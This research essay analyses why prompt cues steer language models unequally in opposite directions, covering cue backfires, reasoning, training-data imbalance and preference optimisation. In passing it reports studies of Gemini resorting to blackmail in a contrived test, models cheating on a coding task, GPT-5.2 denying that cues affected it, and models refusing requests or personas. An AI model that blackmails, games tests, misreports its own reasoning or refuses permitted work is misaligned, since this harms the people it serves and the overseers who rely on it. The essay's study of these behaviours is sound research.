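On triage, 17.7% of the statistically significant cue effects went against the cue. On BBQ, the share was 11.9% in the paper's breakdown by question type and 10.5% in its main text. On DailyDilemmas, it was 0.2%, a single condition. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise found that persuasion rarely backfired when one language model tried to change another's attitude.

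GPT-5.2 produced much of the total number of backfires. Without reasoning, 75% of its significant effects on triage and 73% on BBQ were backfires. With reasoning, the rates fell to 27% and 41%. The published rates imply that GPT-5.2 produced about 35 of the 41 backfires on BBQ, where only about 2% of the other models' significant effects were backfires. Backfires were spread across more models on triage, with rates of 30% for Grok and 25% for Llama, both without reasoning. DeepSeek almost never backfired on either test. The paper opens with an example of a DeepSeek backfire, in which a cue favouring the old led the model to save the young in six of eight runs. Eight runs are too few to generalise from, and DeepSeek with reasoning had no significant backfires on triage.

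No cue is reliably safe or risky across tests:

| Cue | Backfires on triage | Backfires on BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 37.5% | 21.2% |
| What a good assistant would do | 31.4% | 14.3% |
| Survey result | 30.9% | 1.8% |
| User's preference | 10.1% | 7.8% |
| Worked examples | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Emotional appeal | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| Role | 5.0% | 27.8% |

On triage, cues also backfired about twice as often when they opposed the model's existing preference (26.1%) as when they agreed with it (13.1%). Someone who tries to moderate a biased model with a one-line instruction therefore risks making it more biased.

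### Other explanations

Small leanings that the test missed in seemingly neutral baselines are unlikely to explain the asymmetry. With 800 answers, the test would detect a true baseline of 55% about four times in five, and a leaning that small has little effect on log-odds. Blandfort and colleagues also tried stricter definitions of a neutral baseline. When they required the whole confidence interval to lie between 45% and 55%, the asymmetry rate was 43.7% on triage and 36.8% on BBQ, close to the original figures.

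The error from pooling different questions is harder to dismiss, because the audit calculates log-odds from all the answers in a condition together. A BBQ baseline of 50% can come from a mix of questions on which the model always picks the young person and others on which it usually picks the old one.

Blandfort and colleagues rewrote the user-preference cue in ten ways, for example with typos, in capitals or in the passive voice, and tested four models on age. GPT-5.2 saved the young 57% of the time at baseline. Cues favouring the young raised this to between 79% and 94%, but cues favouring the old also raised it, to between 63% and 78%, so they backfired under every wording. For Grok, whether cues favouring the old worked or backfired depended on the wording. It saved the young 90% of the time at baseline and between 73% and 94% of the time with those cues.

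Answer format can also distort moral judgments. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, traced one apparent shift in moral views to the order and wording of the answers. The audit balances the order of its options so that a preference for the first option favours neither group. However, a model that always picks the first option will then score exactly 50% and look neutral, a problem that *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls position lock. This is a smaller concern on triage, where models mostly chose the larger group.

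Any cue that mentions age might move a model toward the young by an amount c, whichever group it favours, while the cue's direction adds or subtracts an amount e. Steerability is then e + c toward the young and e − c toward the old, a difference of 2c even though the model responds equally to both directions. If c is larger than e, the cue for the old moves the model toward the young instead. This describes GPT-5.2 well. With the original wording, its rate of saving the young rose from 57% to 90% under the cue for the young and to 70% under the cue for the old, which gives a c of about 1.2 and an e of about 0.7 in log-odds.

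The same thing happened in a small pilot in which GPT-5.2 chose between patients arriving by private ambulance and patients arriving on foot from a bus station. It chose the patients on foot 47% of the time at baseline, 81% when told that the chief of emergency medicine preferred them, and 88% when told that the chief preferred the ambulance patients. Even adding a false sum to the triage prompt reduced the model's preference for saving the poor by about 11 points.

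The natural control is a cue that mentions a group without favouring it. Blandfort and colleagues tested some of these on triage, such as a survey finding that one group listens to more jazz. For every model tested except Llama without reasoning, cues that favoured a group moved answers more than twice as far as the irrelevant ones. But they did not subtract the irrelevant cue's effect from each direction, so it is unknown how much asymmetry would remain. This is the most serious gap in the audit. A company would see unequal results either way, but a shift shared by both directions is a reaction to the topic rather than resistance to being pushed in one direction.

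Suspicion of manipulation can cause asymmetry only if it is selective, because a model that distrusted all cues would respond weakly in both directions. The triage reasoning shows signs of such selectivity. Given a cue favouring Americans, models sometimes cited the danger of nationalistic bias and saved 9 Nigerians over 10 Americans. But on BBQ, only about 5% of the backfires in DeepSeek's reasoning involved objections of this kind.

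Blandfort and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of 5,200 backfire trials, the model identified the cue and denied that it had any effect. All but 100 of those trials came from GPT-5.2. That model made the same denial in 69% of the triage trials where it had followed the cue, so its denials are weak evidence about why the cues backfired.

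Removing the "unknown" option from BBQ forces a choice, which could create preferences that the model would not otherwise express. The evidence suggests that forcing a choice exaggerates the firmness of preferences more than it changes their direction. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a neutral option to bias tests, including BBQ, rarely changed models' preferences by more than 5 points. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of gender stereotypes about places, found that two-option questions did not create bias and that a third option tended to hide it. However, *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences between values, and they did so at least 48% of the time. None of these studies pushed models in matched directions, so they don't show whether asymmetry would shrink if the audit allowed neutral answers.

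### What reasoning changes

On triage, reasoning made most models harder to steer and less asymmetric. For the four models with a built-in reasoning setting, average asymmetry fell from 1.00 to 0.65 in log-odds, and the backfire rate fell from 24% to 9%. On BBQ, reasoning made three of the four models tested easier to steer.

The type of cue explains part of this difference. Reasoning cut the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and roles by an average of 65% on triage and by 5% to 26% on BBQ, but it more than tripled the effect of worked examples on both tests. In their reasoning text, models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule, which may explain the increase. For instance, when Grok was shown examples that favoured right-handed people, it looked for a reason why right-handedness might be more valuable.

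*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) offers indirect support. It tracked how likely a reasoning model was to give a planted wrong answer as its reasoning progressed. That probability typically reached one half about a third of the way through when the prompt contained misleading evidence, and about 70% of the way through when the prompt simply suggested the answer. If worked examples act like evidence, they can affect more of the reasoning than a suggestion can.

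The triage figures for worked examples have a flaw, because the audit discards cases where the model gives no valid answer. Qwen with reasoning gave no valid answer 15% of the time when the examples favoured the poor and 61% of the time when they favoured the rich.

Other experiments also show that the effect of reasoning depends on the cue. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, had models shop in a simulated online grocery. Reasoning made the models less likely to keep a preselected product (86% of the time, down from 92%) but more likely to choose the product with the best customer ratings (98%, up from 96%). *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models were about as sensitive as other models to a plain suggestion, but more easily swayed by a supposed expert.

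Studies disagree about whether step-by-step reasoning makes models more or less likely to yield to social pressure. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that it usually made six models less likely to adopt an answer suggested by a user or an authority. In Kim and Flanigan's experiment, it raised the rate at which models followed the crowd or the experts on moral questions from 37% to 51%, with increases in both directions of pressure.

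Reasoning also does not reliably remove asymmetry. On BBQ, the share of conditions with a significant asymmetry fell with reasoning from 39% to 21% for DeepSeek and from 36% to 29% for Llama, but rose from 32% to 36% for Qwen and from 21% to 46% for GPT-5.2. A deployer who has tested a model in one reasoning setting will need to test it again before switching to the other.

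## Imbalance in the training data

Blandfort and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't show where the asymmetries they found began. One possible source is the training text. If it covers independence much more thoroughly than security, the model may end up better at expressing independence.

### From uneven text to uneven steering

During SFT, the developer adjusts the model to minimise this loss:

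loss = −average of log π(y | x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the example response, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would reproduce the frequencies in its data, so the frequency of a stance sets the baseline. If 60% of the responses to careers questions recommended the job with more freedom, the model would recommend it 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41.

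The effect of an instruction depends on what followed similar instructions in the training data, and a skewed baseline alone does not make steering asymmetric in log-odds. Suppose that 200 training prompts ask the model to prioritize independence, and 190 of the responses recommend the freer job. Only 20 prompts ask it to prioritize security, and 14 of the responses recommend the steady job, while the other six ignore the request. A model that copied these frequencies would shift by about 2.5 in log-odds under the independence instruction and by about 1.3 under the security instruction.

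The asymmetry here comes from the inconsistent responses, not the small number of security prompts. If 19 of the 20 responses had followed the request, the security instruction would have had the larger effect. But real networks don't copy frequencies perfectly and have to generalise to new questions, and 20 examples cover fewer topics and phrasings than 200. A model trained on appeals to security only in questions about pensions may respond poorly to one in a question about joining a touring band.

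Three kinds of imbalance affect steering. One value may appear more often than its opposite. Preference labels may favor responses that express it. A value may also appear mostly alongside certain other traits, such as a political identity, which makes it hard for the model to express the value without them.

### How often a stance appears

Political text makes up a small part of open training datasets, and most of it leans left. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found an average of 3.16 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. In the Pile, a large pretraining dataset, 4.46% of documents leaned left and 1.75% leaned right. In one supervised fine-tuning dataset, the shares were 2.27% and 0.36%, a ratio of more than six to one. Earlier studies had found that models' output also leans left, but this is only a correlation. Testing whether the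 data causes the lean would require changing the data and retraining the model.

Bhatia and colleagues did this for SFT. Their test questions came from PRISM, a collection of conversations about values between language models and people in 75 countries. They kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, religion and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

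Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from the Llama-3 family and two from Qwen-3, on each of two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists of tasks and responses that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. To estimate the stances in each dataset, they picked out the examples that resembled their test questions. Among these, 72.3% of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

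The models took on these profiles. On immigration, training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. With WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer was within the margin of error of its peak after 9% of training, when the model had seen only about a quarter of the examples once.

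Both runs started from the same base model, so the data caused the difference between them, but it is less clear which feature of the data did. WildChat is more than five times the size of Alpaca, and the two also differ in subject matter, style and the model that wrote the responses. The models' stances match those in their training data, but this is a correlation across two datasets.

Alpaca's skew toward supportive answers is closer to a tendency to agree with whatever the question is about than to a political leaning, since answers in favour of the death penalty and answers in favour of abortion both count as supportive. WildChat's neutral answers are often evasive. In a sample of 500, 62% resembled refusals and 38% gave a balanced answer.

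Bhatia and colleagues measured the stances of these SFT models without trying to steer them, so this experiment explains how a model's initial stance arises but not why some stances are easier to steer toward than others. Their later experiments came closer to answering that question, because one form of preference optimisation strengthened the stance set by SFT more easily than it reversed it.

### SFT in a commercial model

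*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that SFT is similarly important in the company's own commercial models. The team applied only Gemini's SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models. The SFT-only models scored close to the released ones on all the tests, which included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task on which the model could cheat.

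This suggests that later stages such as reinforcement learning added little to these behaviours. It doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, and the team limits the claim to Gemini. None of the tests measured a trade-off between two legitimate values. Reinforcement learning may also matter indirectly, because another model often writes the responses for SFT and can pass on any leaning it got from reinforcement learning.

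Deleting the training examples that express an unwanted leaning often fails to remove it, and Google DeepMind's team investigated why in a follow-up post. The team studied three Gemini behaviors: doubting that the year is 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test, and expressing negative emotion when told repeatedly that it is wrong. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, with responses from a different source each time. The date confusion and the blackmail appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but largely did not with the original Olmo responses, which two other models had written. Since the prompts were the same, the responses made the difference. Negative emotion, however, depended more on the choice of prompts than on which model had answered them.

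The team then mixed the two sets of responses. For 734 of the prompts, at least one response mentioned a date. When the team replaced Olmo's responses to these prompts with Gemini's, the trained model became confused about dates, even though all its other training responses came from the Olmo data. The reverse swap removed the confusion. But when the team deleted the 734 prompts from the Gemini-written set, almost nothing changed. The blackmail results followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

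Deleting examples of a habit from the training data leaves the model to generalise from the examples that remain, while replacing them gives it something else to imitate. The team could not tell whether the model was learning the habit from milder traces of it or inferring a whole character from the rest of the data.

These swaps are good causal evidence because they change one set of responses and hold everything else constant. But the evidence is preliminary, and it concerns odd habits in one model, not values. If values behave the same way, a developer who wants a more balanced careers assistant should rewrite some of the responses that favour independence to favour security, rather than delete them, which may achieve little.

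The number of examples also affected date confusion more than blackmail. When the team mixed the responses at random, date confusion rose steadily with the share that Gemini had written. Blackmail increased even when the team used Gemini's responses for only 89 prompts, all from a safety dataset and all refused by at least one of the models.

### Which responses the labels reward

If the labels in preference data favour independence over security, training can push the model toward independence even when both values appear equally often.

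Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, made an early attempt to count the values in preference data. They sorted 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, into seven categories of value. They trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Most examples concerned knowledge or practical information. In HH-RLHF, the category "wisdom and knowledge" accounted for 33.84% of the preferred responses and 33.71% of the rejected ones. Justice and rights accounted for 1.76% of each.

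This match is weaker evidence than it appears. Differences within pairs could cancel out in the totals if they run in opposite directions. The two versions of an HH-RLHF example also share the whole conversation before the final reply, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each, so it may often have judged nearly the same text twice. People checked 500 of its decisions and found 16% wrong, an error rate far larger than the differences between preferred and rejected responses.

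Bhatia and colleagues compared the two responses within each pair, which avoids the problem with totals. They found that preferred and rejected responses express similar values in both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, another common preference dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found almost identical refusal rates and toxicity levels in preferred and rejected responses.

A newer audit, *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the size of the value difference depends on how the dataset's creators produced the responses. It examined seven datasets without fixing a list of values in advance. It distinguishes measurable preferences, which are the ways paired responses differ, from expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which response people choose.

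They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down the difference between two responses into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, after accounting for length. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
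|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Community Alignment | Recommends off-the-beaten-path options | −7 points |

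Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models and varied mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. For Community Alignment, one model was instructed to write four responses to each prompt that expressed diverse values, so the responses differed in what they recommended. The sustainability result suggests that labels can strongly disfavor a value when the responses differ on it.

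These win rates are correlations. For instance, responses about sustainability may have lost because they answered the question less directly. Movva and colleagues did run one experiment, relabelling harmful examples in LMArena, a site where users vote between models' responses. This improved the safety score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 37%, so the labels had affected what a model learned.

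Even when two responses express different values, people often choose between them for other reasons. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, analysed the written feedback in PRISM's conversations about values and controversies. People cited agreement with the response's values as a reason for their choice in only 11.4% of this feedback, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy. They cited value agreement in 5.7% of cases where the responses were closest in values and 10.4% where they were furthest apart, but most often in cases between these extremes.

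Annotators' stated reasons probably understate the role of values, since an annotator may call a response helpful because it gives the advice they wanted. But labels can also reward a value that nobody had in mind. If the responses that favour independence happen to contain more practical steps, labels from annotators who like practical steps will train the model toward independence.

### Which traits appear together

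Text that expresses a value often reveals other traits of the writer, and a model can learn which traits go together. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested what happens when a prompt asks for an unusual combination. The paper calls a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Many real people fit this description. In a Pew survey, 44.5% of Americans who identified as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

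Seven models wrote statements in the voice of each persona, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the requested stance or its opposite. The table shows how often the statements supported the requested stance, averaged across the models.

| Subject | Stance with no identity | Stance typical of the identity | Stance untypical of the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
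| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

A typical identity made almost no difference to the success rate, but an untypical one lowered it, with an average gap of 9.7 percentage points between the two. GPT-3.5, the most accurate model overall, had almost no gap on race or gender, but its success rate on politics fell from 100% to 83.5%.

The researchers controlled the prompts, so they could establish that the identity caused the drop. They suggest that models overgeneralise from what most members of a group believe. This is still a hypothesis, and testing it would require counting how often each combination of identity and belief appears in the training data.

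An effect like this could produce directional asymmetry when the rest of the prompt fits one value better than the other. If a careers assistant knows that the user is a young artist, it may follow an instruction to favour independence more readily than one to favour security, even though many young artists want security. The assistant's own default character might have a similar effect. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used activation steering to push two open models toward two traits at once. When one of the traits was already natural to the model, it acted as an anchor and the two never interfered destructively. When neither trait was natural, they interfered destructively in 40 of 120 pairs.

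Liu and colleagues also give a reason not to infer steerability from a model's default answers. They asked each model the original survey questions in multiple-choice form, then compared its answers with the stances it was easier to steer toward. The two matched 51.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. They measured steerability as the share of statements that matched the request, rather than the distance from a baseline, so the comparison does not directly test directional asymmetry. Still, the result suggests that a stance can be common in a model's default answers without being easier to bring out by prompting.

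Newer models have similar problems with unusual people. *The Chameleon's Limit* describes a model that refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant on the grounds that the combination was contradictory. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that richer descriptions in the prompt made personas less distinct from one another and often made the simulation less accurate. Some combinations of traits worked much better than others of the same size.

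The stereotyping may come partly from training after pretraining. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models predicted people more accurately than instruction-tuned models and kept more of the diversity of human dialogue. Pretraining text may therefore contain many unusual combinations that instruction-tuned models seldom express.

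Further training can recover some untypical views. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the backstories of real survey respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers. With prompting alone, the models were right 27% to 29% of the time. A training method designed to preserve untypical views raised this to between 38% and 41%.

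The gains varied by subject. On politics, all three models scored exactly 13.8% before training, which suggests they were giving the same stock answers to everyone. Training raised Llama to 48.4% and Mistral to 47.2%. On religion, no model reached 20% even after training. Chu and colleagues tested the models on new people but apparently on the same questions, so part of the improvement may come from learning which answers are common rather than from representing unusual individuals more accurately.

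### What the data of closed models might contain

Outsiders cannot repeat these audits on most commercial models because the training data is unpublished. Google DeepMind's posts show that SFT matters a great deal for Gemini but do not describe the SFT data, so it is unknown how often that data favours security over independence, or which people or models wrote the responses. Without access to the training data for GPT-5.2 and Grok, it is also impossible to say whether uneven data caused the asymmetries that Blandfort and colleagues found in those models.

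With open models, researchers could test the link. They would write two responses of equal quality to each of several thousand prompts, one favouring security and the other independence. They would train copies of a base model on different mixtures of these responses, such as 50:50, 70:30 and 90:10, then steer each copy in both directions on questions where it starts near 50%. If the asymmetry grew with the imbalance, uneven coverage would be a cause of unequal steerability as well as of skewed baselines. Bhatia and colleagues did not steer the SFT models they trained on different data, and Liu and colleagues steered models without varying the data.

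## Why preference optimisation reinforces a leaning more easily than it reverses one

Preference optimisation starts from the stances that SFT has set and penalises the model for moving away from them. This penalty can prevent training from overturning a leaning, but it doesn't by itself make a leaning easier to strengthen than to reverse. The results of the main experiment on this question were also less regular than they appear in its summary.

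### What the penalty does

Reinforcement learning from preferences maximises this quantity:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and a larger β penalises that movement more heavily.

Suppose the careers assistant can give only two answers. The reference model recommends the freer job with probability q, the trained model does so with probability p, and that answer earns Δ more reward than the other. Apart from a constant, the quantity to maximise is:

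pΔ − β[p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The best value of p is where the slope is zero:

Δ − β[ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] = 0

Rearranging gives:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + Δ/β

With more than two responses, each response's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves this general form, which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution.

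A reward gap of a given size therefore shifts the log-odds equally far in either direction, wherever the model started. What changes with the starting point is the gap needed to overturn the leaning:

| Reference split | Gap that brings the minority stance to 50% | Split if the same gap favours the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.41β | 69/31 |
| 75/25 | 1.10β | 90/10 |
| 90/10 | 2.20β | 98.8/1.2 |
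| 99/1 | 4.60β | 99.99/0.01 |

A reward gap in favour of the minority stance makes it the majority only if the gap is large enough to outweigh the model's initial leaning. A gap of β, the weight of the KL penalty, would overturn a 60/40 leaning, but from 90/10 it would raise the minority stance only to about 23%. The penalty therefore makes strong leanings harder to reverse. In percentage points, though, the same gap moves a model further against its leaning than with it, because the majority share cannot exceed 100%. From 90/10, a gap of 2.20β moves the model 40 points against the leaning or 8.8 points with it.

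The penalty is also symmetric during training. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyses reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards, it pulls a probability p back toward its reference value at this rate:

−β · p(1 − p) · (log-odds of p − log-odds of p_ref)

When the pull is converted to log-odds, the factor p(1 − p) disappears, and the pull is β times the distance from the reference, whether the model is above or below it.

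Free text adds a complication because many different responses can express the same stance. If their rewards vary, the stance's total probability depends on the average of exp(reward/β), which high rewards dominate. Suppose half the responses that favour independence receive a reward of 2β, and all other responses receive zero. The log-odds of independence rise by 1.43. If the reward is −2β instead, the log-odds fall by only 0.57. Preference optimisation can therefore produce a directional asymmetry even at its optimum, because of the spread of the rewards rather than the penalty.

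### PPO, DPO and SimPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes a response, a reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty from the score and adjusts the model's weights. Because the model learns only from its own responses, a stance it never expresses can't earn a reward.

DPO works directly on pairs of responses. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The loss for one pair is:

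loss = −log σ(βm)

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability. The loss falls as m rises, and its gradient with respect to m has magnitude β · σ(−βm).

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) has no reference model. Its loss compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and includes a target margin, γ, by which the preferred response should score higher. Training starts from the SFT model, but no term in the loss keeps the model close to it.

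### Training often stops far from the optimum

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, expressed the optimum in terms of the people who label the data. If a share α of them prefers one response, then:

new odds = reference odds × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

This assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of winning a comparison equal the difference in reward. With β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, a 60% majority multiplies the odds by about 58. In a choice between two responses, that would raise the probability of one from 10% to 86%. Even a 56% majority would overturn a 90/10 leaning. If the labellers are unanimous, there is no finite optimum, and perfect training would push the odds toward infinity from any starting point.

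Real models fall far short of this. Chen and colleagues tested how often preference-tuned models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Zephyr-7B-DPO did so for 42% of pairs in one dataset, whereas perfect training would typically have achieved 99%. Adjusting for response length raised the 42% to only 54%.

They then trained three small models with DPO to see what happened to pairs the models initially ranked in the wrong order. In the run they describe most fully, training had corrected fewer than 10% of these pairs by the time held-out loss reached its minimum. The loss had still fallen steadily, mostly because the model widened the margin on pairs it already ranked correctly.

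Response length helps to explain why a leaning is harder to reverse than to reinforce. The loss starts at 0.693 for every pair. If the reference model favours the wrong response by c in log-odds, the loss must fall below −log σ(βc) before the model ranks the preferred response higher. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that favours the wrong response 90 to 10, this threshold is 0.589. But small differences per token add up over a long response. If each token of a 200-token preferred response is 22% less likely than its counterpart in the wrong response, c is about 50 and the loss must fall below 0.007.

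These results concern how a model ranks two particular texts, which may express the same value but differ in style or detail. A model can also come to favour security more without ranking one specific paragraph above another. Still, Chen and colleagues show that a model can keep its old ranking even when a penalty would allow the new one.

Reducing the reference model's influence in the DPO loss helped models rank more preference pairs correctly, but beyond a certain point a GPT-4 judge preferred their output less often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reward maximisation itself creates the pressure to settle on a single outcome, and that the penalty for moving away from the reference model only opposes that pressure. A weaker penalty could therefore replace one strong leaning with another.

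### The experiment with reversed labels

Standard preference pairs seldom differ in the values they express, so Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of pairs that do. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They labelled every supporting response as preferred in one version of the data and every opposing response as preferred in the other. They then trained the same SFT models on each version with PPO, DPO and SimPO, and measured the change in stance on 11 topics.

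The paper concludes that PPO largely preserved the SFT stances, that SimPO changed them modestly, and that DPO strongly reinforced a stance the model already held but only partly reversed one it did not. Its appendix lists the changes for every topic. Averaged over the 11 topics, the share of answers taking the rewarded stance changed as follows:

| SFT model | Method | Labels favour support | Labels favour opposition |
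|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | PPO | 0 points | +5 points |
| | DPO | +42 | +49 |
| | SimPO | +17 | +1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | PPO | −2 | +1 |
| | DPO | +44 | +23 |
| | SimPO | +15 | 0 |
| Alpaca | PPO | +5 | +36 |
| | DPO | +11 | +27 |
| | SimPO | +2 | +2 |

The Alpaca rows have no model name because the appendix prints identical changes for Llama and Qwen, probably through a copying error.

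The paper illustrates DPO's partial reversal with Llama's answers on immigration. Support rose by 53 points when the labels favoured it. For the reversed labels, the main text reports a change in support of 0.46, but the appendix shows this figure as a 46-point rise in opposition, which is nearly as large as the rise in support.

DPO moved Llama further toward opposition than toward support on 6 of the 11 topics. On climate action, it reversed the balance from support to opposition. The changes in the appendix imply that the SFT model supported climate action in at least 40% of its answers and was neutral in at least 41%, so it opposed it in at most 19%. Training on the reversed labels raised opposition by 57 percentage points, making it the majority stance.

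Qwen fits the paper's account much better. DPO moved it further toward support on 9 topics, often by a wide margin. On climate action, reversing the labels cut support by 37 points, but only 8 went to opposition and 28 to neutral answers (figures are rounded). A loss that compares two responses doesn't control the probability of a third. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that DPO can make both responses in a pair less likely, which moves probability to text outside the data.

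The evidence of reinforcement is most consistent on the death penalty. The Alpaca model already opposed it more often than it supported it, and DPO added 49 points to opposition but only 11 to support. Both WildChat models also moved much further toward opposition than toward support. On most other topics, however, the Alpaca model initially leaned toward support but moved further toward opposition, which the ceiling effect may explain.

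PPO's effect also depended on the SFT model. It hardly moved the WildChat models, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty because a smaller β allowed more drift. But PPO moved the Alpaca model further toward opposition than DPO did. One possible reason for the difference is that the WildChat models gave so many neutral answers that PPO had few opinionated ones to reward.

SimPO's result is the hardest to explain by anchoring, because its loss contains no reference model. It moved the WildChat models about 15 points toward support but almost not at all toward opposition. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that SimPO stops updating the model once the preferred response wins by the target margin. The gradient's weight does shrink as the lead grows, but at the margin it is still half its maximum, and this shrinking would not explain why the models barely moved toward opposition.

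The three methods are hard to compare because the learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. This may partly explain DPO's larger effects.

The changes also provide limited evidence about direction. The appendix doesn't list the starting probabilities, so readers can't convert most of the changes to log-odds. Some of the stance labels are ambiguous too. For example, training Llama on responses written to oppose "racism" raised the measured share of answers supporting it by 18 points and the share opposing it by 15.

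### Checking the explanation for DPO

Before DPO training, m is zero for every pair, so the push on m is β/2 whether the reference model gave the preferred response a probability of 90% or 10%. Later, the push is strongest for the pairs whose m has risen least. This contradicts Bhatia and colleagues' explanation of DPO's behaviour, which is that the gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the preferred response a high probability. Some responses may still be easier to change than others, but that comes from what the network has learned and not from the loss.

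At the optimum, the shift from the reference is the reward gap divided by β, so a smaller β allows a larger shift. Bhatia and colleagues report this for PPO, but they also state that a smaller β keeps a DPO model closer to the reference, and they write that their DPO runs with different values of β confirmed their account. A smaller β could keep the model closer in a run that ends early, because β also multiplies the gradient, but that would be an effect of unfinished training.

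The labels in this dataset are unanimous, so perfect optimisation would make the model adopt the preferred stance completely, whatever its starting point. Partial reversal must therefore come from incomplete training or from poor generalisation to the test questions, which differed from the training prompts.

### Elasticity, a pull toward pretraining

DPO and PPO anchor a model to its SFT version. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that models are also anchored to the distribution of text they learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. It has two parts: resistance, in which a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, in which a tuned model returns toward that behaviour when further training opposes the tuning.

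Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, so reducing the training loss is equivalent to compressing the data better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best overall by prioritising the largest dataset. Ji and colleagues consider a large pretraining set, a small alignment set and an even smaller third set that disturbs the model. They derive that, as the third set grows, the model's fit to the pretraining and alignment sets changes at rates inversely proportional to their respective sizes. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger than the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data changes roughly 1,000 times faster.

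They compare this to two springs joined end to end and pulled by the same force. The stiffer spring, which stands for the larger dataset, stretches less.

The test of resistance used three versions of a model saved during SFT and responses collected from each. Earlier versions were trained on the responses of later ones, and later versions on the responses of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions use different target texts, and training loss depends partly on how predictable the text is. Responses from a less-trained model might give a lower loss simply because they are more uniform.

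Rebound was tested by training models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews started out the most positive, but they fell fastest and ended up less positive than the others. The decline eventually levelled off. The pattern was the same when the second round of training worked against safety behaviour. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

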